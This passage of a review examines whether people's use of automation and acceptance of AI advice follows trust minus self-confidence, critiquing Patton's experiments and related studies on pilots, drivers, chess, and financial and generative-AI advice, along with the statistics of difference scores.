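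Self-confidence also added very little in the ship experiment. Trust alone had a correlation of 0.25 with use and explained about 6 percent of the variation. Subtracting self-confidence from trust raised that to about 7 percent. Self-confidence alone had a correlation of only −0.08 with use. The truck experiment, by contrast, supports Lee and Moray, who introduced self-confidence because trust was not enough.

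John Lee's time-series model explained far more of the variance in automation use on the pasteurizer plant. The difference suggests that much of that model's success may have come from its terms for operators' previous choices and personal biases.

The ratings may have been too coarse to show more, because participants gave them only once, on five-point scales, after all the trials. A person who came to distrust the aid in crowded scenes but not in sparse ones could not express that in one rating, and Patton could not check whether T − SC changed with the number of ships.

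### Difficulty and skill

In these experiments, people were mostly no more likely to turn to automation when a task was hard or when they were bad at it. Neither Riley nor Harris and colleagues found that difficulty affected the choice. In Patton's truck experiment, the harder matching task lowered accuracy from 93 to 81 percent at matching and from 63 to 57 percent at dispatching, and participants rated their workload higher. They turned the alert on in 60 percent of the hard blocks and 55 percent of the easy ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .26).

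The rule can explain this result. The alert was equally reliable in both conditions, and trust hardly changed. Self-confidence did not change significantly either, even though people were dispatching worse. They seem not to have noticed the drop, or not to have blamed themselves for it. With both ratings steady, T − SC hardly changed, so the rule would not predict more switching.

In the ship experiment, participants used the automation more when there were more ships, but the difference across all four levels was not significant (p = .13). Patton then compared only the extremes, 5 and 20 ships, because that comparison was the most likely to show an effect, and found a difference (p = .03). Given how she chose the comparison, this is only weak evidence that the number of ships affected use.

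Additional ships also made the task harder for the aid. It highlighted the hostile ship 89 percent of the time with 5 ships and 62 percent with 20. Because both the person and the automation did worse, the rule makes no clear prediction. The table also shows that the aid improved accuracy by about as much with 5 ships as with 20, so participants who cared only about correct answers had about as much reason to turn it on in either case.

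People's accuracy without the aid also had almost no correlation with their use of it (0.007). With 20 ships, people working alone were right only 16 percent of the time, and many still left the aid off. People who had gained more from the aid earlier did not clearly use it more when they had the choice. Patton reports a correlation of 0.20 between improvement and use, with a p-value of .06, but with 50 people the p-value should be about .16.

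Participants in all three lines of research, on Riley's tasks, route planning and ships, therefore failed to match their use of automation to their actual ability. This agrees with the rule insofar as the rule depends on how good people think they are. But following the rule can lead to bad decisions, because a person with inflated self-confidence will leave useful automation off.

Recent work examines how people judge difficulty. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025) starts from the suggestion that people engage automation at the wrong times because they misjudge how hard a task is, and Patton's third experiment found that perceived workload influenced use. *Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* (2025) draws on people's known tendency to mistakenly rate themselves as better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones. If people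 compare themselves with machines as they do with other people, a hard task could make them more willing to delegate even if it is also hard for the machine.

### Does it matter whether people start by hand?

The order in which people try manual and automatic control could affect their later choices, but the studies disagree about how.

| Study | Effect of doing the task manually first | Later use of automation, according to the rule |
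|---|---|---|
| Moray and colleagues (2000) | Higher self-confidence | Lower |
| de Vries and colleagues (2003) | Higher T − SC | Higher |
| Patton, Experiment 1 | No difference in T − SC | No difference |

All three rows come from Patton. She credits the first result to Moray and colleagues, but her bibliography lists a paper that Moray wrote with Rodriguez and Clegg, so the result may not come from the fault-management study. She presents the first two results as similar, and based on them she expected people who started with automation to use it more. Under the rule, the first result supports that expectation, but the second is evidence against it.

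In the truck experiment, participants who started by hand turned the alert on in 65 percent of their choices, compared with 51 percent for those who started with the alert (p = .04). This was not what she had expected, and it did not match the ratings, which were almost identical in the two groups. Average trust was 5.42 and 5.43, and average self-confidence was 6.43 and 6.46. Something other than T − SC must have produced the difference in use, unless the ratings differed before the choice and evened out afterwards.

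Patton suggests that doing the task unaided first made the benefit of the alert easier to notice. But participants may simply have tended to stay in the mode they had just used. Each participant did one block in each mode just before choosing, so those who started by hand had just been using the alert, and the others had just been working by hand. Inertia would therefore lead the group that started by hand to use the alert more, even if first impressions made no difference. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding more blocks, so that some people start and finish by hand before they choose.

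The size of the effect is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of roughly 1 to 27 percentage points if the two groups were about equal in size.

The earlier studies may disagree because manual practice can either build skill, which raises self-confidence, or show people how hard the task is, which makes help more attractive. Building skill seems more likely in a control task that people get better at, and discovering the difficulty seems more likely in a task that stays hard despite practice. When the automation comes first, its quality matters too, because a reliable aid sets a high standard for the person's own later efforts and an erratic one makes manual control look good. This explanation is speculative, but an experimenter could test it by asking people to rate their trust and self-confidence after each block and comparing a task that people can learn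 with one that they can't.

A related question is whether starting with a lot of automation creates a lasting habit. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, gave people a machine-learning aid for finding patterns in ship movements. During training, participants had to use the aid and collect a lot of evidence before answering. When they could decide for themselves, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often than in training, but did better than on trials without it.

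Use of the aid was almost bound to fall somewhat after training, because the training had required people to use it. More usefully, early experience of a good strategy seemed to improve later decisions. If so, short training would be a practical alternative to relying on people's trust and self-confidence to lead them to the right choice.

### Pilots who could hand over tasks

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators, who had flown almost 2,200 hours on average. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer, in which they tracked a target, managed resources, monitored a system and dealt with communications. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt sometimes suggested it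 when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in a 12-item trust checklist. Neither measure predicted how long they kept the automation on or whether they switched it on unprompted. The reliability of the automation made no significant difference to use.

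The type of task mattered a great deal. Each aviator had one opportunity per trial to delegate each task without a prompt, which makes 68 opportunities per task:

| Task | Trials in which aviators delegated it unprompted |
|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Tracking | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| System monitoring | 24 of 68 (35%) |

Ranes and colleagues suggest that people delegate tasks that need continuous attention. Workload affected a different decision, whether to follow a prompt. The aviators' workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed the prompt and 15.9 when they did not.

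This result leaves the rule largely untested, though it seems to count against any model based on trust. Ranes and colleagues did not measure self-confidence. An experienced pilot may be confident about handling communications and less confident about an unfamiliar resource-management game, and the rule would then predict the differences they found between tasks. The trust checklist covered each trial as a whole, so it couldn't explain why an aviator delegated one task and kept another in the same trial. The plant-wide ratings in Lee and Moray's first experiment had the same limitation. Seventeen people are also too few to rule out a modest effect of trust.

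In a better version, aviators would report their trust and self-confidence separately for each of the four tasks. Because they use automation very differently from one task to the next, researchers could then test the rule within each person, where a general liking for automation can't explain the result.

### Drivers

Most people are likely to face this choice while driving. Patton cites research in which familiarity with an automated driving system increased trust in it and led to better use, but familiarity could also change how drivers see their own role.

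Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, tracked the individual choices of 16 drivers, aged 19 to 31, as they took a simulated car through a city. Jain also worked on the penguin game that tested trust and self-confidence together. The car could steer and control its speed by itself, and once this automation became available, the drivers could turn it on or off as they wished. The automation was perfectly reliable, but nobody told the drivers that. Construction zones with workers on the road made parts of the route more demanding. When the car stopped at certain intersections, drivers rated their trust in the automation, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100.

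The model treats each of these three states much as Lee and Moray treated trust. Each state's present value depends on its previous value and on whether the car is in a construction zone. Each driver has a personal threshold for each state, and uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, if perceived risk is below its threshold, or if workload is above its threshold. On average, construction zones lowered trust and raised perceived risk and workload.

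For 13 of the 16 drivers, the fitted model was right more than 80 percent of the time about whether the automation was on. Trust crossed its threshold for nine drivers, perceived risk for five and workload for one, with some drivers counted twice. Trust was therefore the most common influence on use in this group.

The 80 percent figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is. For three of the 13 drivers, no rating ever crossed a threshold, so the model predicted that they would never change mode. It was right all the time for two of them and 90 percent of the time for the third, but people who stay in one mode are easy to predict without measuring trust. Jeevanandam and Jain also took seven drivers whom the model had described well, fitted it to the first half of the drive, and used it to predict the second half. It was right more than 80 percent of the time for four of them, but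 only 36 percent of the time for another.

The model has no term for self-confidence, but it suggests a new way to test the rule. If drivers compare their trust in the car with their confidence in their own driving, each driver's trust threshold should be close to their self-confidence. If two drivers both rate their trust at 60, the one whose self-confidence is 50 should use the automation more than the one whose self-confidence is 80. Jeevanandam and Jain asked participants to rate their ability to drive in the simulator before the main drive. Comparing those ratings with the fitted thresholds would show whether more confident drivers need to trust the car more before they let it take over. Because the ratings came before the choices, the comparison would avoid the main weakness of the truck and ship experiments, although 16 drivers would give only a rough answer.

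A driver's self-confidence can also mean confidence in driving by hand or in monitoring the automation. Lee and Moray used the term for confidence in doing the job by hand. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) examines how moment-to-moment trust in the vehicle relates to drivers' confidence in monitoring it. A good driver may be sure she can handle the car in traffic but doubt that she can stay alert while it drives itself for an hour. Her confidence at the wheel is a reason to drive manually under the original rule, and her doubt about monitoring is another, even though the rule normally predicts that a driver with low self-confidence will hand over control. Researchers who apply the rule to cars therefore have to ask about manual driving and monitoring separately.

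## Does the rule hold for accepting advice from decision aids and AI?

The rule holds only loosely for advice. In some experiments, people accepted more advice when they trusted the aid more and themselves less. In others, only trust or only self-confidence mattered. Researchers have measured self-confidence in different ways. Some asked people how good they were at the task in general, but a person deciding whether to accept advice also considers how sure they are of their answer in that particular case.

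### How advice differs from control

The user of a decision aid sees its advice on every case and can follow or overrule it each time, unlike an operator who hands a pump over to automatic control. Patton concludes from earlier research that when an aid is always present, people's dependence on it varies with its accuracy, the difficulty of the task, their trust and their experience with it. Accuracy and difficulty seem to matter less when people can switch the automation on and off.

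Whether people accept advice is also harder to measure than whether they use a pump controller, because people often agree with an aid without being influenced by it. If a doctor has already diagnosed pneumonia and the aid then suggests pneumonia, her agreement is no evidence of whether she trusts it. Many researchers therefore ask people to answer alone, show them the advice, and let them revise their answer. The informative cases are those where the advice contradicts the first answer.

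Answering before seeing advice may itself make people more skeptical of it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants judged faces before seeing an AI system's advice. They felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made errors. But when the advice led them to correct a wrong answer, they were no more confident than when they made errors.

### A quality-control aid

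Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested the rule on a task modeled on factory quality control. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University judged from the length of vertical bars in a picture whether to pass a product or sort it out. Half the products were faulty. Participants first worked alone, then with one of two aids. Both aids showed a green "Pass" or red "Sort out" cue one second after each picture appeared.

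The strong aid was right 90 percent of the time and the weak aid 70 percent. Participants working alone were right about 81 percent of the time, a figure converted from their measured ability. Half of the participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

On five-point scales, participants rated their confidence in their unaided decisions at 3.48 on average. After training, those with the strong aid rated their trust in it at 3.35, and those with the weak aid rated theirs at 2.53. The rule therefore predicts that people with the weak aid would ignore it. They still followed it to some extent, and their accuracy dropped to about 79 percent. People with the strong aid followed it too little. Without feedback, they were right about 84 percent of the time, but could have reached 90 percent by always following it.

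Feedback raised accuracy to about 89 percent among people with the strong aid but did not improve it among those with the weak one. Wiczorek and Meyer had expected feedback to work by raising trust or lowering excessive self-confidence. They report in the abstract that it raised trust, but they found no significant effect in their analysis. Self-confidence rose, from 3.2 to 4.0 among people with the strong aid. Under the rule, this rise should have made them follow the aid less. However, the later ratings covered decisions people had made with the aid's help, so they may partly reflect confidence in the aid.

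Trust after training correlated at 0.31 with how far people followed the green cues but did not predict how far they followed the red ones. Self-confidence predicted neither. Wiczorek and Meyer concluded that the results do not support the idea that people compare their trust with their self-confidence.

The design gave trust an advantage as a predictor. Half the participants had a much better aid, and they both trusted it more and followed it more. Judging from the published averages, this difference would produce a correlation of about 0.25 between trust and following the aid, even if trust made no difference among people who had the same aid. The experiment did not vary self-confidence in a similar way. Everyone did the same unaided task and rated their confidence once, before they encountered the aid. The study is therefore good evidence that people follow better aids more, but weaker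 evidence that self-confidence is irrelevant.

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they feel they should take some of its advice and also contribute something themselves. They cite 1997 research by Harvey and Fischer, in which even experts accepted about a fifth of the advice novices gave them. Treating the aid as a teammate would explain why people followed the weak aid too much and the strong one too little. Neither general overconfidence nor general distrust can explain both.

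### Chess puzzles and trusses

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found that people's self-confidence, rather than their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions.

*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people who knew the rules of chess each solved 30 puzzles. They chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move, and learned whether that move was advantageous. They then rated their own and the AI's ability to make good chess moves. For half of them, the AI gave good suggestions 80 percent of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20 percent of the time in the last ten. The other half had the less accurate AI first. A good suggestion was the best move found by the chess program Stockfish, and a bad one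 was its seventh-best, which always put the player at a disadvantage.

The experiment predates ChatGPT, and its AI suggested chess moves, which give people less to evaluate than a chatbot's written argument. But its ratings were better timed than those in Patton's experiments, because people gave them after each puzzle, before deciding on the next one.

Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves when the AI was at fault. Suppose a player gives up a sound move for the AI's bad one and learns that her final move hurt her position. If she concludes that she is worse at chess than she thought, she will be more willing to accept the next suggestion, which may also be bad. Lee and Moray's rule can describe each of her choices, because her self-confidence falls relative to her trust, but the AI's failures have made her depend on it more.

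A related study by the same research group, Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, produced a different result. People designed a truss, a framework of bars like those in some bridges, with suggestions from an AI. They were more likely to accept its suggestions when they had more confidence in the AI and less likely when they had more confidence in themselves, as the rule implies. The results may differ because people who play chess know roughly how good they are, whereas few people have a settled opinion of their skill at designing trusses. But the two tasks differ in many ways, and neither study was set up to compare them.

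### Advice from generative AI

The best support for the rule with a language model comes from *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025). In early 2024, the researchers asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, including a staff retreat and a dinner party. Before planning each event, participants rated their confidence in doing it themselves and their confidence in the AI's help. They could then press a button to see a plan from GPT-4. Everyone who pressed it saw the same plan for that event, which the researchers had generated in advance so that skill at writing prompts would not matter.

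Participants asked for the plan 81 percent of the time. A one-standard-deviation increase in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five, and the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about five. This matches the rule, which gives trust and self-confidence equal and opposite weight. Participants also gave their ratings before making the choice.

Asking for advice is closer to switching automation on than to accepting a recommendation. Once participants had seen the AI's plan, their self-confidence and their confidence in the AI mattered much less. Colombatto and colleagues measured how similar each participant's final plan was to the AI's on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence lowered the similarity by only 0.03, and the same increase in confidence in the AI raised it by 0.02. These figures cover only people who had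 asked for the advice, most of whom had already decided that it would be useful.

Many of the people who requested advice from the AI copied its plan closely. The researchers had removed one important step from each AI plan. That step appeared in only 15 percent of the plans by people who had requested the advice, compared with 30 percent of the plans by people who had declined it.

In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or work alone. Seeing the advice raised confidence in the AI. The researchers report that it also raised self-confidence, but the evidence is weak, because people who started with average self-confidence ended up at the same level with or without the advice.

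In a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, people who were more confident in generative AI reported thinking less critically when they used it, while people who were more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. But the survey measured the effort people said they had made, not whether they accepted the AI's advice, and a worker may check an answer thoroughly and still accept all of it.

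Self-confidence had a large effect in a study of personal finance. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analyzed the choices of 455 people who made eight decisions about topics such as credit cards and retirement planning, with advice written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The participants never learned which answers were right. In the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a sound option that differed from the person's first choice.

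Among people who had received advice on every decision, those who rated their own financial skills highest switched to the recommended option 38 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the others. Both groups received sound advice, so the gap must come from differences between the people. Wolczynski and colleagues don't report how well confidence in the AI predicted acceptance, so we can't tell from the study whether that or self-confidence had more influence.

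Another result from the experiment fits the rule less well. For about half the participants, the AI withheld its advice on two of the earlier decisions. In the last two decisions, self-rated experts in this group accepted its recommendations 53 percent of the time, 15 percentage points more than experts who had always received advice. Yet Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that withholding advice had changed the experts' confidence in their own answers or in the AI's. Acceptance therefore seems to have risen while trust minus self-confidence stayed the same.

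Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgment, and that a break keeps them receptive. This is plausible, but they estimate that the lower mental burden accounts for an increase of only about 2 percentage points.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found that some ways of showing an AI's uncertainty lowered people's self-confidence without changing how often they agreed with the AI. They gave 192 people difficult medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants also saw how uncertain the model was. Those who saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, or a score for each step of the reasoning, became less confident in their own answers but did not agree with the model more. Those who saw uncertain words highlighted agreed with it more.

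If only self-confidence had fallen, the rule would predict more agreement. But showing the model's uncertainty could also lower trust in the model, and the two changes might cancel out. Participants also had the model's response when they answered, so doubts about their own answers may partly have been doubts about the model's.

### Confidence in general and in the answer at hand

A person's confidence in their general ability can predict one choice while their confidence in a particular answer predicts the opposite. A chess player might rate her own play at 8 out of 10 and the AI's at 7. If the rule is applied to those ratings, it predicts that she will keep her own move whenever the AI disagrees. But in a puzzle with an unfamiliar position, she is more or less guessing and rates her confidence in her move at 4. Comparing that 4 with the AI's 7 predicts that she will accept the AI's suggestion.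 In the next puzzle, she sees a forced checkmate and is certain of her move, so both comparisons predict that she will keep it.

Several experiments show that people's confidence in a particular answer helps predict whether they will change it after seeing advice. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, people judged the direction of moving dots and then saw the answer of a human or machine partner. Their confidence in their first answer was a better predictor of whether they would change it than their accuracy or the difficulty of the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 trials in which 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42 percent. The sample is small and the researchers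 had not planned this analysis in advance, but the direction of the effect is consistent with the rule.

However, general confidence also has a separate influence. In their main analysis, Wolczynski and colleagues controlled for how confident people were in each first answer, and self-rated experts' odds of accepting the advice were still only about a third of other people's. Someone who thinks he is good with money may therefore resist advice even on a question where he has little idea of the answer.

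The distinction also changes what Wiczorek and Meyer's results mean. When there are only two possible answers, and the person and the aid make unrelated errors, the best policy is to side with whichever is more likely to be right about that case. A person who is right 81 percent of the time overall will be nearly certain about some pictures and almost guessing on others. Whenever that person is less than 70 percent sure, even the weak aid is more likely to be right. Someone who followed it only in those cases would be right about 84 percent of the time, which is better than either alone.

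So people can sensibly follow an aid that they trust less than their own general ability, and this fits a case-by-case version of the rule. Wiczorek and Meyer's participants did this poorly, since their accuracy fell with the weak aid. They may have followed it on the wrong pictures, or looked less carefully because they had help. Confidence ratings for each picture would show which.

Researchers also have to measure confidence before people see the advice. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports that among students who worked with AI help, those who relied on it more were more confident in their final answers, with a correlation of 0.36. Anyone who treated that rating as self-confidence would conclude that confident people accept more advice, even though the advice may have made them confident.

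*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) explores whether people's self-confidence moves toward the confidence an AI expresses, as it moves toward other members' confidence in human groups. If so, an AI that expresses high confidence could raise people's trust and self-confidence together and leave the difference between them unchanged.

### When does the comparison predict acceptance?

| Study | What people decided | Which belief predicted it |
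|---|---|---|
| Wiczorek and Meyer | How far to follow a cue about each product | Trust, for green cues only |
| Chong and colleagues, chess | Whether to accept a suggested move | Self-confidence |
| Carnegie Mellon University, truss | Whether to accept a suggested design step | Both, in opposite directions |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Whether to ask for an AI's plan | Both, in opposite directions |
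| Wolczynski and colleagues | Whether to switch to a recommended option | Self-rated expertise (effect of trust not reported) |

Comparing trust with self-confidence seems to predict reliance best when people must choose between their own judgment and the machine's, and least well when they can blend the two. Trust and self-confidence both had large effects on whether people asked for a plan. Once people had the plan, they could use as much of it as they liked, and the effects were small.

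In *A new model for calculating human trust behavior during human-AI collaboration*, Ding, Pan and colleagues (2025) also studied an either-or choice. Twenty-one people watched five balls move toward a point and picked the one that would arrive first. They then saw a simulated AI's recommendation and decided whose answer would count. The researchers predicted these decisions from each person's estimated confidence in their own answer and in the AI's. They calculated these estimates from the difficulty of the task and the AI's record instead of from ratings. The model predicted 97.6 percent of the decisions correctly. That figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers set each person's cutoff for trusting the AI at the value that gave the most correct predictions.

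The payoffs in this experiment show that people shouldn't always follow the source they consider more reliable. Participants won or lost 30 points if they relied on the AI, but only 10 if they relied on themselves. The model therefore compares two expected scores:

expected score with the AI = 30 × (2 × chance that the AI is right − 1)

expected score alone = 10 × (2 × chance that the person is right − 1)

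Someone who is 90 percent sure of her own answer and gives the AI a 70 percent chance of being right can expect 8 points from her own answer and 12 from the AI's. She should choose the AI's answer even though she trusts the AI less than herself. The simple rule predicts that she will choose her own because it leaves out how many points she can win or lose with each choice.

Trust is likely to matter more than self-confidence when the aids differ greatly in quality and nothing in the task changes people's self-confidence, as in the quality-control experiment. An average rating of self-confidence also hides the cases where people are unsure and most need advice, so self-confidence may look less important than it is.

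Self-confidence is likely to dominate when everyone receives equally good advice, as in the last two financial decisions, because differences in acceptance must then come mostly from differences between people. It may also dominate when people can't tell whose mistake caused a bad result. In the chess experiment, players got feedback on a final move that might have been their own or the AI's, and a bad AI lowered their opinion of themselves. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, where each score clearly belonged to either the person or the AI, an AI that was right only 60 percent of the time lowered people's confidence in the AI but not in themselves.

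## Is trust minus self-confidence the right measure?

Trust minus self-confidence (T − SC) is a good summary of Lee and Moray's rule, but a poor variable for testing it. Subtracting one rating from the other builds in assumptions that researchers could check by keeping the ratings separate. When Colleen Patton compared the two approaches in her third experiment, T − SC predicted use of an automated aid hardly better than self-confidence alone. Even if T − SC predicted use perfectly, operators might still be choosing badly, or for reasons other than their beliefs.

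### What subtraction assumes

Suppose a researcher predicts use from the difference between the ratings with a straight line:

use = c + b × (T − SC)

Multiplying out the bracket gives:

use = c + b × T − b × SC

The same number, b, now applies to both ratings. One more point of trust has to raise use by exactly as much as one more point of self-confidence lowers it. An equation with separate weights doesn't require this:

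use = c + b₁ × T + b₂ × SC

Using the difference score assumes that b₂ equals −b₁. Suppose the true weights are 2 for trust and −18 for self-confidence, so that use depends almost entirely on self-confidence. If the two ratings are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a line predicting use from T − SC will have a slope of 10. The slope will also be 10 if the true weights are 10 and −10, so a researcher can't tell from the slope alone whether trust matters.

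Subtracting self-confidence from trust also assumes that operators rate both on the same scale. An operator might rate her trust at 70 for a controller she expects to be right nine times in ten, and her self-confidence at 70 for a task she expects to get right seven times in ten. Her T − SC is zero, although she expects the controller to do better. The constant c can correct for this if everyone rates trust too low by the same amount, but not if people differ in how they use the two scales.

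The third assumption is that only the gap matters and not the level. Ratings of 90 for trust and 80 for self-confidence give the same difference as ratings of 20 and 10. The first operator expects either mode to work well, and the second expects trouble from both. If they can only choose who runs the pump, the same gap may well lead to the same choice. But in a real plant the second operator could also call for help or slow production. A researcher can test for an effect of level by adding a product term:

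use = c + b₁ × T + b₂ × SC + b₃ × (T × SC)

If b₃ is not zero, the effect of trust on use depends on the operator's self-confidence, so the difference between the two is not enough to predict use.

### Edwards's case against difference scores

These problems are well known in management research, where researchers often subtract one measure from another, such as the pay employees want from the pay they get. In *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, Edwards (1994) argued that researchers should enter both measures in the equation and test whether their weights are equal and opposite. He relaxed the assumptions behind difference scores in data on actual and desired job attributes, and the share of variance explained in job satisfaction nearly tripled on average.

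One of his objections concerns reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences and not noise. Subtracting two ratings removes what they have in common but keeps the errors in both. If the ratings vary equally and are equally reliable, a standard formula gives the result:

reliability of the difference = (reliability of each rating − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

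On the rebuilt milk plant, trust and self-confidence had a correlation of about 0.6. If each rating had a reliability of 0.8, the reliability of T − SC would be 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5, so half of its variation would be noise. In a study where the correlation was 0.2, the same ratings would give T − SC a reliability of 0.75.

A more basic problem is that a difference can predict an outcome even when only one of its parts matters. *Ten Difference Score Myths* (Edwards, 2001) gives the example of the "met expectations" hypothesis, that employees are satisfied when a job meets their expectations. Studies that subtracted expectations from experiences often supported it. Later studies used the two as separate variables and found that satisfaction depended on people's experiences, regardless of their expectations. Similarly, T − SC could predict use even if trust had no effect.

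Asking people to make the comparison themselves doesn't avoid the problem, because they then have to do the subtraction in their heads, and they may not do it consistently. Edwards reanalyzed data in which people rated what they had, what they wanted and the gap between the two for 13 aspects of their jobs. The two ratings had opposite and roughly equal weights in the reported gap, as they would in a subtraction, for only five aspects.

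Patton, who cites Edwards's criticism, tried such direct questions. She asked participants how much they agreed that the automation was better than them at the task, and that they were better than the automation. The combined answers correlated with automation use at 0.24, compared with 0.32 for trust minus self-confidence.

John Tisak and Carlla Smith, who debated Edwards in 1994, argued that a difference can represent a distinct concept and that each study has to establish how reliable it is. The first argument has some force for automation. When a person has to choose between two options, a theory of choice naturally predicts that they will pick the better one, which is a prediction about how the two compare. Subtraction also cancels some rating habits. If an operator marks every scale ten points too high, the extra ten points disappear from T − SC.

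The regression method assumes that people's ratings contain no measurement error, a weakness that Edwards (2009) acknowledges in *Latent variable modeling in congruence research*. Answers to single questions about trust and self-confidence certainly contain some error, and it may be larger in one rating than in the other. The noisier rating would then tend to look less important than it is.

None of these replies justifies skipping the test. If the comparison determines the choice, the separate weights for trust and self-confidence should be about equal and opposite, and the researcher loses nothing by checking. Edwards also requires that the ratings predict the outcome, and that adding their squares and products doesn't improve the prediction.

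### Two, 15 or 28 ships

Patton's third experiment provides figures for a rough version of this test. She recruited 90 people online and analyzed the results of 86. Their task was to find a hostile ship, and the aid was the same as in her second experiment. One group started with 2 other ships and the second group with 28, and then both had 15. Both groups worked by hand and with the aid before they could choose on each trial whether to use it. They rated their trust and self-confidence after each block of trials with a choice.

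The plan was to make 15 ships seem hard to people who had just seen 2, and easy to people who had just seen 28. It didn't work. The two groups rated the difficulty of 15 ships at 3.97 and 4.15 out of 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the number of ships itself made a large difference:

| Other ships | Correct answers, with and without the aid | Average T − SC | Use of the aid when optional |
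|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | −0.11 | 45% |
| 15 | 56% | +0.97 | 78% |
| 28 | 49% | +1.18 | 83% |

The group averages fit the rule well. People used the aid a little less than half the time when their trust and self-confidence were about equal, and much more when trust was higher. Most of the change came from self-confidence. In the group that went from 2 ships to 15, average self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43, while trust in the aid stayed at 3.2.

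The rule did much less well at predicting which individuals would use the aid. Across all the blocks with a choice, T − SC had a correlation of 0.32 with use, self-confidence −0.28 and trust 0.12. T − SC therefore explained about 10 percent of the variance in use, and self-confidence alone about 8 percent. If each of the 86 people counts as one data point, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.32 runs from about 0.12 to 0.50, so the small advantage of T − SC could be due to chance. (Patton's own significance tests seem to count every block separately, which makes the results look more certain than they are.)

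The correlations also changed with the number of ships:

| Other ships | Trust and use | Self-confidence and use | T − SC and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.21 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.16 | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| 28 | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.28 |

(The dissertation's text gives 0.12 instead of 0.05 for T − SC with 2 ships.) With 2 ships, people who rated either their trust or their self-confidence highly tended to use the aid less. Subtracting one rating from the other canceled most of this out, so T − SC obscured a relationship that was visible with self-confidence alone. With 28 ships, trust predicted use better than self-confidence did. Only 41 people did the 2-ship trials with a choice, and 45 did the 28-ship ones, so it would take a larger study to show that the relative predictive strength of trust and self-confidence really changes with difficulty.

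Patton then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds that a person uses the aid. When she included both ratings along with perceived workload and difficulty, the weight was −0.53 for self-confidence and 0.39 for trust. After she added the number of ships, self-confidence still predicted use, with a weight of −0.45, but trust no longer did so significantly. This is only weak evidence that trust doesn't matter, because its effect was barely significant before (p = .03) and a slight change was enough to make it nonsignificant.

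The weights of −0.53 and 0.39 are nearly equal and opposite. They differ in size by 0.14, which could easily be due to chance, judging from the published standard errors. The data therefore meet that part of Edwards's test, but they don't meet the part about products, because the product of trust and self-confidence had a weight of −0.40 (p < .01) when Patton added it. This means that trust made less difference to use among people who were more confident in themselves. The levels of trust and self-confidence therefore seem to matter, and the difference score leaves them out.

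It is too early to replace T − SC with a formula that includes this product. Williams and colleagues found the reverse pattern in the penguin game they studied, where trust mattered most among self-confident players. Weighting trust and self-confidence separately would also have improved prediction very little in Patton's experiment. If the two ratings varied equally, her correlations imply that the best pair of weights would have explained about 11 percent of the variance instead of 10. The main reason to keep the two ratings separate is to find out which one matters and when.

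### How weak is the link between trust and dependence?

Whatever its faults, T − SC did better in this experiment than trust alone usually does. Patton's dissertation reviews studies that measured both trust and dependence, and lists 25 correlations between the two, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. Both extremes come from experiments with the pasteurizer plant, the lowest from Lee and Moray's first and the highest from Muir and Moray's second.

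The dissertation's results section reports a weighted mean correlation of 0.15 between trust and dependence, but later chapters give 0.13 and 0.11. The 25 listed correlations average 0.145 if each counts equally and 0.165 if weighted by number of participants. The best figure to use is therefore 0.15, although it is closer to the simple average than to the weighted one. A correlation of 0.15 means that trust explains about 2 percent of the variance in dependence.

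In the abstract of the published version, Patton and Wickens call the average correlation "quite low" without giving a number. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) report in *Transparent systems, opaque results* that it was not statistically significant. Wickens worked on both papers, so the second is not an outside assessment of the first.

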